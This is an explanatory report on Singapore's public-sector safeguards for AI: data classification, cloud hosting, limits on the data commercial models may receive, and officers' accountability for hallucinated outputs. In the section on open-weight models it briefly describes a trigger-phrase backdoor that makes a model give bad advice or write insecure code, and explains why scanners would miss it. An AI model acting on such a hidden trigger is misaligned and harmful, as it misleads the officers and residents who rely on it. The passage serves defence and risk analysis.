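# Chan Cheow Hoe on safeguards and risk in Singapore's public-sector use of AI

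## Chan Cheow Hoe's posts and the government's data rules before ChatGPT

Chan Cheow Hoe was Government Chief Digital Technology Officer, the Singapore government's senior technology adviser, when ChatGPT reached the country's civil service around the start of 2023. According to press reports from that year, he described three safeguards for AI in government: limits on the data that a company's AI model may receive, protection against false outputs, and a human officer who is accountable for the result. He came to public service from banks and consulting companies, and his public record is much fuller on cloud computing than on AI. His cloud record is relevant to AI because the limits on the data an AI model may receive follow the limits on what a company's data centre may hold, and the government had settled most of the data centre limits before ChatGPT existed.

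ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers by predicting the next word. The news agency Bernama points out, in an article on lawyers' use of such tools, that predicting a word is not the same as discerning a fact. The model can therefore produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. Staff at the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds and runs digital systems for Singapore's public service, saw a mild example when they asked ChatGPT where their headquarters was. GovTech's *Understanding generative AI* calls the answer inaccurate, and ChatGPT seems to have mixed up the headquarters with another GovTech site.

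A company owns and runs a commercial model, and receives whatever users send to it. Users can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so a government can use one without sending anything to the developer.

### What Chan's posts let him decide

Chan entered government on 1 April 2014 as Government Chief Information Officer at the Infocomm Development Authority, where he was also an assistant chief executive. According to the World Economic Forum's short profile *Chan Cheow-Hoe*, the job covered the government's central IT systems and infrastructure and the delivery of new public services. In October 2016 the government restructured the authority, creating GovTech. Chan helped build the agency from scattered technology teams, and by 2018 he was its deputy chief executive, in charge of product management and development.

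Chan took on a second title, Government Chief Digital Technology Officer, on 1 November 2018, while keeping his GovTech job. The new post sat in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, then under the Prime Minister's Office. According to *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints Government Chief Digital Technology Officer* (2018), an announcement now kept by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), he became the government's adviser on digital technology and head of profession for its technology engineers. He was to lead the development of digital infrastructure and technical talent, and to oversee platforms that agencies could share.

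Some biographies, including O'Reilly's book chapter *Cheow Hoe Chan*, also date this title to 2014. The chapter probably confuses the two posts. The 2014 date cannot be right because the holder reports to the permanent secretary (the top civil servant) of the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group, which dates only from May 2017.

In early 2023 Chan gave up the GovTech post, kept the government-wide title and became a senior adviser to the Economic Development Board, to help attract technology companies and talent to Singapore. He explained on LinkedIn that keeping all three jobs would have deprived him of sleep, as iTnews Asia's *Chan Cheow Hoe takes up advisory role in EDB* reported. The timing matters for his later remarks on AI because he no longer helped to run GovTech while it was building Pair, the government's own chatbot. Goh Wei Boon, until then head of the Centre for Strategic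 Infocomm Technologies, became GovTech's chief executive on 1 June 2023, as the agency had announced in March (GovTech, 2023).

Chan still held the adviser's title in late 2023, when he gave an interview at a conference run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. By 2025 it had passed to Goh, whom GovTech (2025) listed among the speakers at its Innovation Day as both Government Chief Digital Technology Officer and the agency's chief executive. No announcement of the handover was found, so Chan's departure can only be dated to between late 2023 and 2025.

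The 2018 announcement gave him infrastructure, shared platforms, talent and a voice as adviser. It gave him no authority over data rules, and it did not mention AI. When the civil service needed rules for ChatGPT, other people supplied and defended them:

- In February 2023 Janil Puthucheary, the minister in charge of GovTech, told Parliament about plans to pilot Pair and weigh the results before a wider release (Puthucheary, in *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT*).
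- At the start of May the Ministry of Communications and Information e-mailed guidelines on AI tools to all civil servants, according to The Straits Times' *Public officers allowed to use ChatGPT and other AI* (2023).
- The minister Josephine Teo described the purpose of such guidelines to Parliament that month as clarifying accountability and safeguarding data (Teo, in *Leverage new AI technologies in Government services*).
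- In July the director of the National AI Office, Weng Wanyi, answered for the rules in public (Weng, in *Public service will manage risks of using AI*).

Chan may have advised on any of this, since advice was his job, but he has made no known statement about drafting the guidelines.

### How the government grades its data

Data classification grades information by the harm its disclosure would cause, and each grade has its own handling rules. Singapore keeps those rules in a government-wide manual that officials call IM8, which has set data security standards since 2001. GovTech's *Instruction Manual for ICT&SS Management* explains that the requirements for a system depend on how critical it is and on its security and sensitivity grades.

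The security grade shows how closely the government must guard the information. The grades relevant here, from lowest to highest, are Official (Open), Official (Closed), Restricted and Confidential. Some Confidential information is labelled "Cloud-Eligible", which means a commercial cloud may host it.

The sensitivity grade measures the harm that a leak would do to the people or firms the data describe. It comes from the Information Sensitivity Framework, which the government introduced in November 2018. The framework's usual examples are vehicle licence data, which may be non-sensitive, and a person's history of infectious disease, which may be highly sensitive.

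A system has both a security classification and a sensitivity level. ApplySG, a tool agencies use to build application forms, takes data up to Confidential (Cloud-Eligible) and Sensitive High, according to GovTech's *ApplySG FAQs*. Glow, another government service, takes data only up to Official (Closed) and Non-Sensitive, according to AskGov's *What is the security and sensitivity level of Glow?* Sensitive Normal is the level between Non-Sensitive and Sensitive High. GovTech probably means this level when it clears Pair for data classified "Restricted", "Sensitive" and "Normal".

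T. S. Sakthivel, a director at GovTech, gave a practical reason for the two scales in *Singapore Government Cloud Journey and Experience* (2023), slides for a workshop that February. Agencies tended to over-classify their systems, Sakthivel reported, and the remedy was to take privacy out of the security grade and give it separate markers. A database of ordinary citizens' details could then drop to a lower security grade and still keep strong protection for the people in it. The slides present this reform as part of cloud strategy because it let agencies move systems to commercial providers. An outsider cannot tell how many of those systems had been graded too high and how many were downgraded because the move required it.

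Agencies and individual officers do the grading. An agency assesses the risk when it acquires a dataset, when it builds a system that will hold data about people or firms, and when it first uses older data that nobody has assessed, then chooses protective measures to match. The person handling a single document decides its grade. Under Smart Nation Singapore's *Government Data Security Policies*, a public summary of the manual, software that guards against leaks must be able to read the grade "as determined by the user", and must warn the user about risky actions and block forbidden ones. An officer who grades a document too low therefore weakens any control that relies on the label. The government also has tools that automatically detect sensitive data in e-mails, which partly guard against this.

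A grade mostly affects where data may be stored and who may access them. Restricted data must stay on a commercial cloud in Singapore, with access only to overseas services that the government has approved. Access to highly sensitive data is stricter. Where practicable, officers are to open sensitive data only on secured platforms that log each visit, with limits on how much they can retrieve and for how long. Users whom the agency considers high-risk, who may include outside vendors, must work in an isolated environment and cannot copy anything out of it. Agencies can also scramble names and identity numbers, or replace them with tokens, so that a stolen file is of little use. Most of this is guidance for agencies to apply according to risk, and practice will differ between agencies, according to the public summary.

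### The 2019 review of data security

The scheme was months old when a series of leaks prompted a wider review. In 2018 attackers had stolen the medical records of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a public healthcare group. Early in 2019 someone posted Singapore's HIV registry online, using a copy that a medical officer had apparently downloaded to a thumb drive years before. A contractor repairing a blood donor database left it on an unsecured server open to anyone online. In March 2019 Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong convened a committee of ministers and outside experts, which reported that November.

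Its inspectors examined 336 of the government's 2,840 systems, across 94 agencies. About three quarters of the agencies had broken at least one of the manual's rules, according to the annexes of the Public Sector Data Security Review Committee. The most common failings were not reviewing the activity logs of accounts with special privileges, not checking whether staff still needed their access, and e-mailing highly sensitive data without encryption. The inspectors rated 64% of agencies low-risk, 23% medium-risk and 13% high-risk. They had deliberately favoured systems with sensitive data or outside contractors, so the figures probably overstate how bad the average system was. But they do show that agencies were still breaking basic rules in a detailed manual that had been in force for 18 years and was backed by regular audits.

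The Public Sector Data Security Review Committee (2019) made five main recommendations, all of which the government accepted:

1. Protect data better, through 13 technical and 10 procedural measures.
2. Detect incidents faster and respond to them by a standard process.
3. Train every public officer in data security.
4. Make leaders, individuals and contractors accountable.
5. Put named bodies in charge.

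The 23 measures were to reach 80% of government systems by the end of 2021. The remaining systems needed rebuilding first and had until the end of 2023. In its 2020 budget the government set aside $1 billion over three years for cybersecurity and data security, according to MDDI's *Review of public sector data security practices*.

Two of the committee's choices bear on AI. The first is to hold individual officers accountable rather than fine agencies, since a fine would only move public money from one part of the government to another. An officer who recklessly or maliciously mishandles government data faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The second concerns contractors, which include any company that runs a language model for an agency. The committee wanted agencies to vet outside firms before hiring them, monitor them during the contract and manage their exit,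 and it wanted the law to cover employees of those firms who misuse personal data.

The committee's letter to the Prime Minister carries ten names, including Puthucheary's but not Chan's. Oversight of data security went to the Digital Government Executive Committee, which a permanent secretary chairs, rather than to Chan's post, with a new Government Data Security Unit to lead the work.

### The move to commercial cloud

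Chan's own part is easier to document in the move to commercial cloud, which is computing that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out from their data centres. It was Lee who announced the move in October 2018 at GovTech's developer conference, as Computer Weekly's *Singapore government makes bold cloud move* reported. The government would shift most of its systems to commercial providers over five years, beginning with the less sensitive ones, and keep a small number of very sensitive and critical systems under its own control.

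Chan became one of the main people explaining the policy. At an industry briefing in June 2019, he called it a myth that the government was moving to commercial cloud to save money. "Cost is not the primary motive," he said, according to GovTech's *Soaring high with commercial cloud* (2019). He wanted access to the tools and services that developers around the world build on these platforms, and he hoped that firms and individuals would contribute to government applications in the same way. GovTech's official factsheet, *Leveraging Commercial Cloud to Accelerate Digital Transformation*, also put access to leading technology first, but listed cost savings among the benefits.

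The migration went roughly to plan. By June 2020 more than 150 systems graded Restricted or below had moved, according to GovTech's *Doubling down on cloud to deliver better government services* (2020). The share of such systems on commercial cloud rose from 15% before the 2019 financial year to 64% in the 2022 financial year, according to Sakthivel's slides. The government beat its target of 70% by the end of 2023. Goh's *Opening Remarks* (2024) gave a figure of 79% of eligible systems for that December, and GovInsider's *The road to cloud* reported more than 80% in 2024. These figures depend on which systems the government itself counts as eligible.

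Chan gave his fullest account of the safeguards at the AWS conference in late 2023, speaking to Computer Weekly for *Inside the Singapore government's cloud journey*. Three conditions had been non-negotiable from the start: critical and private data had to stay in Singapore, connections between the government's own machines and the cloud had to be secure, and every system had to meet a security baseline, for instance by using automated set-up to prevent configuration mistakes. Chan said the first condition "came not from me or security, but from a legal point of view". Data held in Singapore remain subject to its laws, including the Official Secrets Act.

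For more sensitive systems, these conditions were not enough. "Everything is kind of like a black box," Chan said of the commercial clouds. He wanted to know how the providers ran them and how long a data centre would keep working if it lost its internet connection. The government held workshops with the large providers, and AWS was the most ready to meet its terms, with a service called Dedicated Local Zones. Agencies could then choose ordinary commercial cloud for quick deployment, a government-managed version for data that had to stay in the country, or the dedicated zones for highly sensitive and critical work. Chan was speaking at an AWS event, so his praise for the product calls for some caution. His complaint about black boxes is more credible, because AWS is unlikely to have asked for it.

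He had made a similar argument at a Google Cloud summit in Singapore on 31 May 2023 (date from MDDI's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence Government Cloud Cluster* (2023)). He said that people would not use technology they did not trust, and that a more secure version of the government's cloud platform would let more confidential work move to it (ZDNET's *Singapore puts AI on the cloud to boost public sector deployment*). A set of Google AI tools that agencies could reach through that platform was launched at the same summit, so language models entered government through a system that already had security classifications and access controls. In January 2024, the ministry told Parliament that its approach to language models was consistent with the existing framework for handling classified information on the internet and the commercial cloud (MDDI's *MCI's response to PQ on Regulations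 on Input Prompts* (2024)), and in July 2026 MDDI (2026) confirmed that the approach still applied.

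## Which government data may reach a commercial model, 2023 to 2026

Chan made his firmest public remarks on AI models and the security of government data at the Google Cloud summit on 31 May 2023. He said the government had been talking to Google since February about an AI platform. Computer Weekly's *Singapore government teams up with Google Cloud on AI* reported that agencies and private firms would be able to choose Google's models, other companies' models or open-source ones from a "model garden".

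Chan is not known to have said which grades of data a language model may receive. The limits on data for AI came from ministers and GovTech. His remark at the summit about moving more confidential work to a more secure platform, which ZDNET reported, was about cloud systems in general. At an AWS summit in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, he compared moving to the cloud with a young person leaving home, which is exciting but "full of risks", according to GovInsider's *Singapore on track to achieving cloud migration targets*.

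### The rule given to Parliament in January 2024

Under the May 2023 guidelines, officers were not to put sensitive information into ChatGPT and similar tools, The Straits Times reported. The guidelines did not settle what officers could put into a tool the government had a contract for.

Two members of Parliament asked about this in January 2024. Gerald Giam of the opposition Workers' Party explains in *Preventing disclosure of confidential data through ChatGPT* that he was worried by a leak at Samsung, whose engineers had reportedly pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. He also cited a survey by the security company LayerX, in which 6% of employees had pasted sensitive data into such tools. Tan Wu Meng asked whether the government would develop its own AI, so that no private firm or foreign-controlled cloud would have to process officers' prompts.

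The minister, Josephine Teo, replied to both in writing with a rule in three levels (Teo, in *Regulations on Input Prompts for Large Language Models*):

- Highly sensitive applications and data stay off the internet.
- For sensitive data, agencies may adapt open-source models, but must run them on government servers and computers.
- For less sensitive data, private companies may own and manage the models, under contracts that cover non-retention of data and limit its use in training other products or models.

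What Teo called "open-source" models are open-weight models.

Each level guards against different risks. Keeping data off the internet makes it much harder for an outside attacker to reach them and for an officer to paste them into a public chatbot by mistake. When an open-weight model runs on a government computer, its developer never receives the prompts, and so cannot keep them, lose them in a breach or give them to anyone.

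When the government uses a commercial model, it relies on the contract to protect the data it sends. The contract can require the company to delete prompts, so that they cannot be stolen in a later breach, and not to train on them, so that a future model cannot repeat a passage from a government paper to another customer. But a contract cannot stop an officer from sending data that should have stayed within government. To address that risk, the government said it had technical measures that screen for sensitive data, visual reminders for users, and governance measures to enforce compliance (MDDI).

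Giam got only part of what he asked for. He wanted to know which companies had signed non-disclosure agreements and how the government checked that they complied, but Teo named no companies and did not explain the checks. The lack of names matters less, because ministers and agencies had already announced arrangements with the main suppliers, Microsoft and Google, in 2023. Without an explanation of the checks, the public has to trust that the suppliers comply.

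The rule was also too vague for an officer to apply directly, because Teo did not say which of the government's security and sensitivity grades counted as "sensitive" or "less sensitive".

### Two arrangements of 2023

Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft cloud service that gives customers access to OpenAI's models, which power ChatGPT. In February 2023, Puthucheary told Parliament that the government had an agreement with Azure OpenAI to keep government information confidential, and that civil servants would still write anything containing highly confidential or sensitive information themselves (Puthucheary). In July, he described a more permissive arrangement in *STACKx Data & AI 2023 (Opening Remarks)*, saying that heightened security let officers use "relatively sensitive data" in Pair without worrying that the provider would retain it (Puthucheary, 2023).

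So an officer who could not paste a memo into ChatGPT might be allowed to paste it into Pair. Similar models would process the memo in both cases, but the provider would receive it on different terms. The limits of this permission are less clear, because "relatively sensitive" is not a classification grade either.

The AI Government Cloud Cluster, the platform Chan spoke about in May 2023, ran in a dedicated Google Cloud environment in Singapore. From June, agencies could reach it through the government's existing cloud platform, Government on Commercial Cloud (GCC). It offered computers with Nvidia's A100 chips, a repository of models, tools for building chatbots with little or no programming, and access controls. Agencies could also audit the sources behind a model's outputs (MDDI). GovTech was the first agency to use it, and explored Google's models for Pair. Computer Weekly reported that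 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, was expected to adapt models there for work such as detecting money laundering.

The platform did not clearly fit the rule that Teo later gave Parliament. An agency could choose an open-weight model from the repository and keep its prompts away from the model's developer, but the model would still run on Google's machines. It was unclear in 2024 whether those machines counted as "Government servers and computers". GovTech's current rules nearly settle the question by listing GCC among the environments that an agency owns or manages.

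### The current thresholds

In July 2026 another member of Parliament, Fadli Fawzi, asked what the government had done to strengthen its rules on putting classified and unclassified data into AI chatbots. In reply, MDDI reaffirmed the approach of January 2024 and named no particular change. GovTech's *Generative AI*, a catalogue of controls for government systems, gives the detail and does use the official grades.

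The central requirement is zero data retention, a provider's binding commitment not to keep prompts or answers after processing them. In practice, the provider may keep them for up to 24 hours, but no longer for any purpose, and may not use them to train or improve a model. GovTech has already obtained this commitment for selected models on the government's shared platforms, but a team using one of them must still enable any settings the commitment depends on, or its data could be unprotected.

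The commitment has to cover more than the model, because an AI application may also send text to a web search service, a service that ranks search results, or a filter that checks the answer. Different companies may run these services. GovTech applies the same limits to all of them, since a sensitive phrase is as exposed in a search query as in a prompt.

Three invented documents show how the thresholds work for a team building an application that sends text to a company's model.

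The first example is an internal staffing plan graded Restricted and Sensitive Normal. The team needs a zero data retention commitment and must access the model from an environment authorised for Restricted data, such as GCC. GovTech recommends hosting the model in Singapore where possible, but allows overseas hosting at this grade.

A spreadsheet of patients' infectious diseases might also be only Restricted on the security scale. If its owner grades it Sensitive High, however, the team must follow the conditions for Confidential (Cloud-Eligible) data. The model must run in Singapore or be on a list of services that GovTech has approved. The retention commitment still applies, and the environment must have clearance for Confidential (Cloud-Eligible) data, as GCC does.

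The strictest limits apply to a paper on a trade negotiation, graded Confidential without the cloud-eligible label. The team may use only a model hosted in Singapore, and GovTech's approved list provides no exception. The team again needs the retention commitment, as well as an environment authorised for Confidential data (GovTech's example is GCC+). For the other two documents, it could also use a finished AI product that a company runs online, subject to similar limits on hosting and retention. But GovTech's rule for such products has no entry for Confidential data, presumably because they may not receive any.

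All three documents can therefore reach a commercial model. That is hard to reconcile with Teo's answer, which, read plainly, required an open-weight model on government computers for sensitive data. Perhaps Teo meant "sensitive" to cover only material above these grades. More likely, GovTech has relaxed the thresholds as models hosted in Singapore and retention agreements became available. In early 2023, Puthucheary had reserved highly confidential writing for civil servants, whereas GovTech now publishes conditions for processing Confidential data with AI. MDDI can fairly say that the approach is the same, since the safeguards still become stricter as the grade rises, but it did not explain in its reply how much a company's model may now receive.

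Agencies have limited room to depart from these conditions. GovTech's template for system security plans, also titled *Generative AI*, puts the hosting and retention conditions at Level 0 and most other AI controls at Level 1. Agencies must apply to a central AI Development Group to depart from a Level 1 control, and the template describes no similar process for Level 0. An annex to the catalogue does allow some exceptions.

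File uploads need their own control because an officer can send hundreds of pages without reading them. Applications must have safeguards against files that exceed the permitted grade "individually or collectively". "Collectively" matters because ten harmless lists may together reveal something that none reveals alone. GovTech suggests software that monitors uploads, limits on bulk uploads, or asking users to confirm each file's grade. Internal applications must also display the highest grade they accept at or near the input box. Monitoring software may catch some errors, but the other measures work only if the officer knows the right grade and stops to think about it.

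The data Samsung leaked was source code, and officials have begun to worry about code too. AI coding tools need to read a program to change it. GovTech's chief technology officer has argued that the government cannot keep code safe "without proper code classification", according to GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too*.

### Foreign demands for data

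Most of the leading commercial models belong to foreign companies, and a foreign government might order one of them to disclose what Singapore's officers have sent it. In April 2026, Andre Low, a member of Parliament, asked whether foreign vendors' AI platforms could process citizens' data and, if so, what would prevent foreign governments from using their own laws to compel disclosure.

MDDI (2026) confirmed that the government uses international vendors. It said vendors get access only to the data they need, and are expected to encrypt data, control who can log in and retain nothing. Some data may also have to stay in Singapore. MDDI wrote that these safeguards "help to prevent" unauthorised disclosure, including disclosure demanded by foreign governments.

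Low had asked what would ensure it, so this was a weaker assurance than he wanted, though probably the honest one. A contract does not bind the vendor's home government, and a vendor forced to choose between breaking a contract in Singapore and defying a court at home may well break the contract. Hosting in Singapore puts the data under Singapore's law, as Chan said of the cloud, but the company remains subject to its own country's law. Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a model generally needs readable text to produce an answer.

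Zero data retention is the strongest of these protections, because a vendor cannot hand over what it has deleted. But the vendor may still hold the data for up to 24 hours, and a foreign court might order it to start keeping copies. The likelihood of such an order depends on relations between governments, and there is no public record of one affecting Singapore's data.

An open-weight model on government computers avoids the problem, since no vendor holds the data. A commercial model may now offer much of the same protection. Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* (2025) reports that government agencies and regulated industries in Singapore are to run Google's most powerful models in their own data centres. If prompts never leave the agency's machines, Google should have little to hand over in response to an order. In her 2024 answer, Teo paired government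 computers with open-source models. This arrangement puts commercial models on government computers, a combination her rule did not include.

### Hidden flaws in open-weight models

Running a model on a government computer keeps its developer from seeing the data, but does not make the model trustworthy. In *Keynote Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the SICW High Level Panel*, Puthucheary warned that attackers can insert backdoors, hidden ways to control or misuse a system, into open-source AI components. GovTech also lists malicious changes and backdoors among the dangers of open-weight models, and states that the risks remain even in isolated environments under government control.

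Some model file formats can carry instructions that a computer runs when it opens the model, so a malicious file could take over the machine. By default, agencies may use only Safetensors and GGUF, two formats that GovTech considers safe in this respect. They must also scan the model files for malicious code, and scan the software that loads them, before use and periodically afterwards. GovTech recommends checking that software's code for known weaknesses and then testing it while it runs, because some weaknesses appear only then. Agencies must fix or reduce any problems they find and formally accept any remaining risk.

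These checks work much better against malicious code than against harmful behaviour trained into the model. Someone could train a model to answer normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase, and then to give bad advice or write insecure software. The model file would contain only numbers in an approved format, so a scanner looking for malicious code would find nothing. GovTech separately requires agencies to test AI applications for unsafe outputs, including with hostile prompts, but testers would have to use the right phrase to trigger the behaviour. Isolation limits the damage because a model with no outside connection cannot easily send a document to anyone, though its answers can still mislead the officers who read them.

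## False outputs and the officer's responsibility, 2023 to 2026

Even an isolated model that nobody has tampered with can mislead officers, because language models hallucinate as a by-product of how they compose text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), Singapore's guidance on managing such systems, lists hallucination among the risks that generative AI introduced, whereas bias and misuse were already known from older AI.

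Limits on data control which text reaches a model and what the provider may keep, but they do not prevent hallucination, which arises when the model generates its answer. If an officer asks for the income ceiling of a housing grant and the model gives a false figure, that figure is just as wrong on a restricted government server as on a public website, and deleting the prompt afterwards does not correct it. Data limits may even make false answers slightly more likely, because an officer who has to leave out the details of a case gives the model less to work from, and the model may fill the gaps with false details.

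A government that wants reliable answers therefore needs a second safeguard, and Singapore has mostly relied on the officer who uses the tool. Protection against false outputs and human accountability are both associated with Chan, but no statement by him on either has been found. Two reports of his speech of 31 May 2023 contain nothing from him on these points. ZDNET quoted a warning about hallucinations from Aditya Thareja, an executive at the agricultural technology company Jiva, who was worried about giving farmers wrong advice. Lim, in *SNDGO and Google Cloud to accelerate AI adoption in public sector*, reported Chan's views on slow adoption of technology but none on errors.

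Chan talked about accountability in *Bypassing Bureaucracy to Innovate Through Digital Transformation*, an interview that AWS released as a podcast in April 2024. He said leaders should work alongside their teams and "get your hands very dirty because that shows accountability". This was management advice, and he did not apply it to AI.

### The rule that officers answer for their work

The official rule dates from 28 February 2023. Yip Hon Weng, a member of Parliament, had asked how the government would validate the accuracy of reports and speeches written with ChatGPT's help. Puthucheary replied that Pair would help with parts of the writing, such as summarising long reference material, exploring related ideas and making text clearer. Officers who used it were still "directly responsible" for policy decisions and for the accuracy of their documents. His answer mostly covered who would be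 responsible, and he did not mention any test or second reader to check accuracy.

The May 2023 guidelines added an instruction for officers to vet all AI-generated work for accuracy and compliance with copyright law, The Straits Times reported. The guidelines also covered people who developed AI applications for the government, who were to test the applications for accuracy and robustness.

Vetting a tool's answers and testing the tool catch different problems. A developer can test a tool with hundreds of questions to estimate how often it is wrong, but an officer can't use that estimate to determine whether a particular answer is wrong. The officer can investigate that answer, but probably sees too few answers to work out how reliable the tool is.

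When a chatbot answers the public directly, no officer reads the answer first, so preventing false answers depends almost entirely on testing. Teo told Parliament in May 2023 that the government would need a period of experimentation to ensure accurate and reliable responses before using the new technology to improve its public chatbots. Two months later Weng promised that the public service would be "extra careful" with services that interact with the public. In August 2026 the government was still beta testing a chatbot for official information. GovTech and the Public Service Division said that it did not replace helplines or the officers who speak to the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). Officers can correct a false answer only if the resident doubts it enough to call.

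Replies that officers draft with AI fall between internal work and public chatbots, because an officer reads the text but a resident relies on it. Valerie Lee, a member of Parliament, asked what safeguards applied to these replies. On 7 May MDDI (2026) answered that AI tools go through safety and accuracy testing before officers may use them, and that officers "remain responsible for the replies they draft, even if aided by AI tools". MDDI gave no accuracy threshold and did not say that a colleague must approve a draft.

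The rule has hardly changed since February 2023, when Pair was still in development, but it now applies to far more work. By August 2026, almost 70% of public officers regularly used AI tools to analyse information, prepare drafts and process documents (MDDI, 2026). MDDI also said that agencies must have human oversight for their AI systems, but did not specify what form this should take.

### What "human in the loop" leaves unclear

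People often call this arrangement keeping a "human in the loop". The phrase does not distinguish between three duties that different people can hold: checking the output, having the authority to reject it, and answering for the harm if it is wrong.

Checking takes time, knowledge and access to the sources. An officer who handles parking appeals every day can probably spot a wrong fine, but may be unable to judge a summary of a long engineering report without reading the report, which removes most of the benefit of the summary.

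An officer's authority to reject an AI output depends on their position and on how the agency has set up the tool. Anyone can delete a bad paragraph from a draft, but it is much harder for a junior officer to stop a system that sorts thousands of applications, even after noticing that it keeps making the same mistake. An agency can still blame officers for harm when they lacked the power to reject the output or had no realistic chance of catching the error.

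Singapore's rule clearly makes officers responsible for their work, and fairly clearly requires them to check it. Ministers have said less about officers' authority. Puthucheary left policy decisions with officers, which implies that they can overrule a draft, but he did not explain what they should do about a tool that is often wrong.

Roy Ka-Wei Lee, a researcher in human-centred AI, and Brian Lim, who runs Wisma AI, address this gap in *A 'human in the loop' isn't enough* (The Straits Times, 2026). They argue that a civil servant must be able to recognise a case unusual enough to escalate. They want professionals to study cases where AI was wrong or uncertain, learn when they may stop a system, and rehearse doing so.

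### The exchange of July 2023

Ong and Allen, two researchers at Singapore Management University, had already questioned in *ChatGPT and the public service* (2023) whether individual responsibility would be enough. They noted that language models can produce serious errors in a convincing, authoritative tone, and expected these tools to multiply the "facts" that somebody has to check, many with no human author. False legal citations that went undetected in court could threaten the integrity of the legal system, and research full of misinformation could lead to bad policy. They accepted using a model to summarise text or draft a decision letter, but thought the models of 2023 were far too unreliable to determine which law applied, let alone decide an application.

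Ong and Allen's argument about accountability would hold even for a more reliable model. Legal accountability often depends on what an individual knew or intended, and in a large organisation it can be difficult to attribute a decision to one person. They called this the "problem of many hands" and thought AI made it worse. For example, a resident might lose a grant because of a false statement in a letter that an officer signed, after a company trained the model, GovTech built the tool, the agency chose to use it and a manager set a target of 60 letters a day. Making the officer responsible settles who is accountable, but perhaps unfairly, and it gives the other four little reason to change anything. Ong and Allen accepted that the government's position might settle some questions, but wanted "deeper and more detailed reflection" before tools like this became a systematic part of the public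 service.

They also pointed out that an accurate text can still be the wrong one to send. An American university had caused a backlash by using ChatGPT to help write a condolence message after a shooting. Fact-checking would not have prevented the backlash, because people expected a human to write the message.

Ong and Allen wanted rules tailored to each use. An agency would ask whether officers use the tool to generate ideas or to search for facts, whether they are qualified to check the output, and how the result might affect the public. Under such rules, a list of suggested headings could get a light review, while a letter refusing a benefit would need a much stricter one.

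Weng replied on 15 July, after The Straits Times had published a shorter version of the article. Weng agreed that the two had "spotted the problems and the potential", repeated that every officer was responsible for their own work, and pointed out that ChatGPT was only about seven months old. Weng ended by saying that the office had used Pair, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to improve the letter and took full responsibility for it.

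The letter was an honest demonstration but an easy case, because it was only three short paragraphs about the government's own policy. The director who signed it could check every sentence, reject any of them and answer for the result. Ong and Allen were more concerned about workflows that divide those duties among several people. Weng did not respond to that concern, though a short newspaper letter left little room to do so.

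### How many errors get past a reviewer

No published figure has turned up for how often Pair's drafts contain serious errors, or how many of those errors officers catch. A calculation with invented numbers can still show what the rule depends on. Suppose officers produce 20,000 drafts with AI, 2% of the drafts contain one serious error each, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Of the 400 faulty drafts, reviewers correct 320 and send out the other 80 uncorrected. The other rows of the table use different assumptions.

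| Illustrative case | Faulty drafts | Caught | Sent out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% faulty, reviewers catch 80% | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| 2% faulty, reviewers catch 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5% faulty, reviewers catch 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5% faulty, reviewers catch 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |

In the first case, one reply in 250 goes out with a serious error. That rate might be tolerable for messages about library opening hours, but it is much harder to accept for decisions on benefits or medical subsidies.

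The last row matters most as models improve. Its model makes a quarter as many errors as the one in the first row, but the number that reach residents falls only from 80 to 60, because reviewers are half as likely to catch each one. Reviewers might well become less careful, since it is difficult to stay suspicious of a tool that is nearly always right. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer reads on average 199 sound drafts for each faulty one.

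A second reviewer would help. If that person also caught 80%, only 16 of the 80 errors would remain, but the real number would probably be higher. The errors that get past the first reviewer are likely to be the most plausible ones, such as a believable date or a citation in the right format, and these may fool the second reviewer as well.

The recent Singaporean sources on this problem offer arguments and warnings but no measured catch rates. Lee and Lim, writing in The Straits Times, compare an employee who oversees 10 AI decisions a day, and may review them properly, with one who oversees 10,000 and cannot. They expect that people who receive hundreds of approval requests a day will eventually click "approve" without thinking. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Singapore insists humans stay in charge*, organisations should also keep human review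 effective over time "notwithstanding automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These warnings make a constant catch rate of 80% look optimistic for routine work.

Lee and Lim propose supervising the system as a whole, as well as its consequential decisions. In their healthcare example, if an AI tool behaves unexpectedly, the hospital could take it offline, send its cases back to clinicians and review its recent decisions before using it again. An agency could supervise a drafting tool in much the same way, by checking a random sample of sent replies against the sources, recording the errors, and withdrawing the tool if they became too common. If the agency kept the original drafts, it could also use the sample to calculate the catch rate that is now missing, but it would find the errors in sent replies only after residents had received them.

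### Who is liable for the remaining errors

In May 2026, Cai Yinzhou, a member of Parliament, asked about those remaining errors. He asked whether existing law could deal with serious harm from a language model when risks persist "even after reasonable precautions have been taken". He also asked whether the government was considering strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault.

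In its reply of 7 May, MDDI (2026) conceded that risks may remain despite reasonable safeguards. It cited the guidelines in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, along with the Online Criminal Harms Act and Singapore's misinformation laws. Courts could also apply existing principles of contract law and of tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. MDDI neither proposed strict liability nor ruled it out. It said it shared Cai's concerns and would consult practitioners, academics and industry on whether there were gaps in accountability.

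Existing law probably leaves a gap in the case Cai described. The statutes MDDI named deal with online crime and falsehoods, and would seldom help a resident who lost money because of an honest mistake in an official reply. A negligence claim generally requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care, but Cai asked about a situation in which everyone had taken it. A contract claim would rarely be available either, because a resident who writes to a ministry rarely has a contract with it.

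Strict liability would close the gap by making the agency or its supplier pay. There is a good case for this because both benefit from the faster work and are better placed than residents to reduce errors. But it might discourage agencies from using tools that make fewer mistakes than tired officers do, and suppliers would probably charge more to cover the risk.

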